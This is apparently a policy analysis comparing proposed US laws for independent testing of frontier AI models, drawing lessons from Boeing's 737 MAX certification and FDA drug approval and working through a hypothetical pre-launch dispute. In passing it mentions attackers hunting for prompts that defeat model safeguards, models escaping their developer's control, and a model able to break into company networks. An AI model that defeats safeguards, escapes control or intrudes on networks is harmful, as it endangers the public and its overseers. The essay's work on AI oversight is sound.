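Aviation has long depended on private testers. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allows manufacturers' employees to check much of a new aircraft on its behalf, because it doesn't have enough engineers to do it all itself. Boeing's employees did this for the 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in 2017. The plane had new software called MCAS that could push its nose down when a single sensor gave a wrong reading. MCAS contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

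A House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake in a simulator. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Boeing had not told the FAA about this result. The committee also found cases in which FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favor.

An AI law should therefore make sure that bad results reach the government, and that officials can't quietly ignore them. The FRONTIER Act does well on the first point. Verifiers could see unredacted records and talk to staff, and they would have to describe any limits on their access in their reports. But the bill's section on verifiers' access doesn't mention fine-tuning a model or studying its activations. A developer could argue that such access was not "reasonably necessary", so the regulator should settle the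 question in its rules.

The bill does less to stop officials from overruling the experts. The Commerce Secretary would have to consult the under secretary in charge of AI security before issuing an emergency order, but could go ahead without that official's agreement. The Secretary would also have to prepare a technical assessment, but only after publishing methods for making one, and a Secretary who never published any would be exempt.

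Aircraft are much easier to certify than AI models. Regulators expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to occur no more than roughly once in a billion hours of flight, and engineers can estimate that rate from the failure rates of individual parts. An AI model has no parts with known failure rates. To show by testing alone that a model fails less than once in a billion trials, testers would need about three billion trials without a failure. Attackers also spend months looking for prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, whereas nobody outside Boeing was trying to set off its MCAS flight-control software. Even an honest verifier would therefore know less about a model than the FAA knows about a plane.

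### What counts as too dangerous?

In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Consumer Reports, Common Cause and others wrote to the Senate asking for mandatory independent audits and binding safety standards set by the government rather than the companies (ARI, 2026). The SAFE AI Act would provide both. The FRONTIER Act would require audits, but without binding federal standards, the verifiers would have to decide much of what counts as a pass themselves.

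The July text does give them a principle. A developer has reduced the risk enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely each is and how large. The earlier worked example made the same comparison with invented figures. The principle is sensible but hard for a verifier to apply, because somebody who is good at breaking safeguards may not know how much a new model will benefit hospitals or software companies.

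Emergency orders have a narrower standard. The Commerce Secretary would have to find a present or impending risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Unlike the Atlantic Council's test of "broad, ongoing harm", this standard would let the government act before anyone had been hurt. But 200 separate ransomware attacks costing $10 million each would not meet it, even though they would do $2 billion of damage in total. Anthropic's draft uses the same two figures and covers only biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape their developer's control.

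The July text also defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The regulator may raise this threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to train equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computing power, those models will fall outside the law, and only Congress will be able to extend it to cover them.

Better definitions would not fix weak tests. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology objected that the evaluations and audits in a federal framework proposed by OpenAI relied on methods that did not yet exist. The SAFE AI Act has the government write the standards, but government experts would start from the same immature science. The first standards should probably cover what testers can already measure, such as how many expert hours it takes to break a model's safeguards, and should be easy to revise.

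### When the tests would start

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem. If METR's time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow 32-fold in that time. Even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, government evaluators would not have to be inside the companies until mid-2028.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would be no quicker. The regulator would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would have a year from the first suitable license to retain a verifier. That is about 18 months even if the regulator issued the first license on the day the rules were due.

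Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but for the first 18 months would have no new system for finding out which models to stop. Congress can avoid most of this gap by making early access for testers compulsory on the day a bill passes. Standards take time to write, but this requirement does not depend on them, and five developers already give CAISI early access voluntarily.

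Warner's 45-day window would be a good starting point. It includes about 32 weekdays, compared with 20 to 22 in the longest window under Trump's order, and would leave time to fix a fault and test again. But a rule that applies only to release would not cover models used internally. The SAFE AI Act covers those models explicitly, and the FRONTIER Act covers them through its periodic assessments.

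Anthropic released three versions of Fable in about five months, so two new versions could come out in the six months between regular reports. The July text partly makes up for this long gap. If the verifier concludes that a new ability invalidates an earlier assessment, it must report this within seven days. The regulator can also order an extra assessment at any time.

The states may act first. The three main bills would leave stronger state laws in place, while Anthropic's draft would override some. California's proposed Assure Act would put outside safety auditors in major AI companies (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that the founder of Encode AI Action, an advocacy group, thinks California could act within months. A state agency would lack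 the NSA's classified knowledge of hacking, but it could require companies to let competent auditors in.

The White House accord is the fastest of the proposals, since every frontier developer is supposed to have an outside auditor by the new year. But no AI statute gives those auditors a right to see anything or requires developers to act on what they find. Their work will therefore be performative, in the sense used earlier, unless the developers choose to respond to it.

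### What drug approval gets right

The SAFE AI Act's two stages of testing resemble the way the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines. A company must apply to the FDA before it first gives a new drug to people, and the agency has 30 days to object. If the trials go well, the company must submit the results and get a second approval before it can sell the drug. The FDA examines the detailed data behind the company's conclusions, not just a summary.

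A drug company has to show that its drug is safe and effective, and if the evidence is unclear, the drug stays off the market. The MONITOR Act would apply the same default to AI models. Under the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft, a model could go on sale unless somebody stopped it.

Whether a release can go ahead without the government's approval matters most when reviewers run out of time. In 1960, a new drug could go on sale in the United States after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, a newly hired FDA reviewer, thought the evidence for the sedative thalidomide was inadequate. She repeatedly found the application incomplete and asked for more data, which kept the 60 days from running out. By the time the company gave up, doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of children. In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval and required the FDA to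 approve each new drug before it could be sold.

A deadline can protect a developer from endless delay without forcing testers to approve a model they haven't been able to examine. Warner's 45 days, for example, should start only when the developer has handed over a working version of the model and the information the testers need. Under this rule, the configuration fault in UK AISI's copy of GPT-5.5 would have stopped the clock until OpenAI supplied a working copy.

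The FDA also publishes its reviewers' assessments of new drugs after approving them, including important disagreements within the review team. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to publish a redacted version of each verifier's report. This is less than the FDA does, because the developer would make the redactions, though the regulator could review them. The public would still learn far more than it does from CAISI now.

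The comparison with drugs fails in several ways. The FDA aims to complete a standard review of a new drug in about ten months. At their current pace, AI time horizons would grow almost sevenfold in that time, so a model might be obsolete before it was approved. Developers may also alter a model every few weeks, whereas a drug's chemistry doesn't change after approval. Drug trials can estimate side effects because future patients will resemble those in the trial, but attackers look for unusual requests that nobody tested. Unlike a drug stored in a laboratory, a model can also cause harm before release by breaking into another company's computers.

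AI therefore needs a shorter review that developers repeat more often, with monitoring to catch what the review misses. Drug approval is a better guide to who should prove what, and to what happens during the review, than to how long the review should take.

### A dispute ten days before launch

Suppose a developer plans to launch a model on June 30. On June 20, testers conclude that it can break into well-defended company networks. The developer replies that the testers' simulated network was too easy, and that rival models can do the same. The three designs below would handle this dispute very differently.

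Once the SAFE AI Act was fully in force, government evaluators would have tested earlier versions before the developer's staff began using them, so a surprise this late would be less likely. If one happened anyway, the evaluators would compare the result with the government's standard, and the Commerce Secretary could block the launch while they repeated the disputed test. The sponsors promise due process in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). The developer would need it, because otherwise a Secretary who disliked the company could treat a disputed result as settled.

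Under the July FRONTIER Act, the outcome would depend on whether the verifier considered the danger imminent and catastrophic. If not, the ordinary procedure would apply:

1. The verifier sends a supplemental report by June 27.
2. The developer has until July 4 to describe its repairs.
3. The verifier has until July 11 to judge whether they are adequate.
4. The developer has until July 18 to send its response and the verifier's opinion to the government.

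Nothing in these steps prevents the launch on June 30, and the developer's answer isn't due until four days later.

If the verifier considered the risk imminent and catastrophic, it would have to refer the model to the Commerce Secretary by June 23. The Secretary could then issue a provisional order. The order would take effect when the developer received it and stay in force during the dispute unless a successful challenge suspended it. The developer's best argument would be its claim about rival models, because the bill's definition of a cyber-weapon risk excludes help that is publicly available. Anthropic made the same argument about Fable 5 in June, but under the bill the Secretary would have to answer it in writing before making the order final.

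Under Anthropic's draft, the evaluator would also have to report an imminent risk by June 23, within 72 hours of finishing its assessment. The Commerce Department would then have a week to persuade a judge. Courts can act within days in an emergency, but a judge faced with two sets of experts and a disputed simulation might want longer. If the judge had not ruled by June 30, the developer could launch.

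Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, says the draft arguably makes it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. That seems right if the court procedure replaced the export controls that the Commerce Department used in June to take Fable 5 offline without asking a judge. Anthropic had just been subject to that power, so it had an obvious reason to want a judge's approval required. It also had a fair point, since the legal basis of the June order was doubtful. But a court can protect a developer without approving an order in advance, by reviewing it promptly after the government issues it.

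These designs differ in who has to wait while the experts argue. The worked example suggests that the developer should usually wait. In that example, releasing a flagged model did 25 units of expected harm, while holding it back did 5. A two-week pause would do less harm than that, since most of the 5 units come from losing the model's benefits for much longer.

In the same example, suppose a second team uses the pause to retest all 128 flagged models, with the same error rates and without knowing the first team's results. It would flag about 26 of the 32 dangerous models again but only about 10 of the 96 safe ones, so a safe model would very likely pass. But about 7% of the models that passed would be dangerous, slightly above the 5% at which release becomes worthwhile. Passing one retest should therefore shorten the pause but not end it automatically. The developer should also have to repair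 the weakness or show that its safeguards contain it.

### The closest fit

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to meeting the six conditions. It would give testers the deepest access and the earliest tests, and it attaches a consequence to a bad result. Its liability rule would also give developers a financial reason to heed that result, at least for harm that models do on their own initiative. The bill is weakest on competence, because the government doesn't yet have the staff, and on independence from politicians, because the Commerce Secretary would make the final decision.

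The MONITOR Act has the safest default, but a licensing system depends on the quality of its testers. It would also need the safeguards that courts expect of a licensing system under the First Amendment. The FRONTIER Act would leave more dangerous models on the market while people exchanged reports about them, but its rules for written orders and publication are worth copying. Anthropic's draft best protects developers from arbitrary government action, but it gives the government the least power to stop a release.

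Congress could combine the better parts of these proposals. Government evaluators would test the largest developers' models before internal use and before release, as in the SAFE AI Act. The evaluators would follow the FRONTIER Act's reporting rules, sending every finding to the regulator and a redacted version to the public. A serious finding would pause a launch for two weeks while a second team checked the result. The Secretary could extend the pause only with a written finding from the testers, and the developer could challenge it in court within days.

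Such a law would still need funding for perhaps 150 to 200 skilled testers, which IFP estimates would cost roughly $70–90 million a year. Congress would also have to be willing to start the access requirement immediately and revise the standards as the tests improved.
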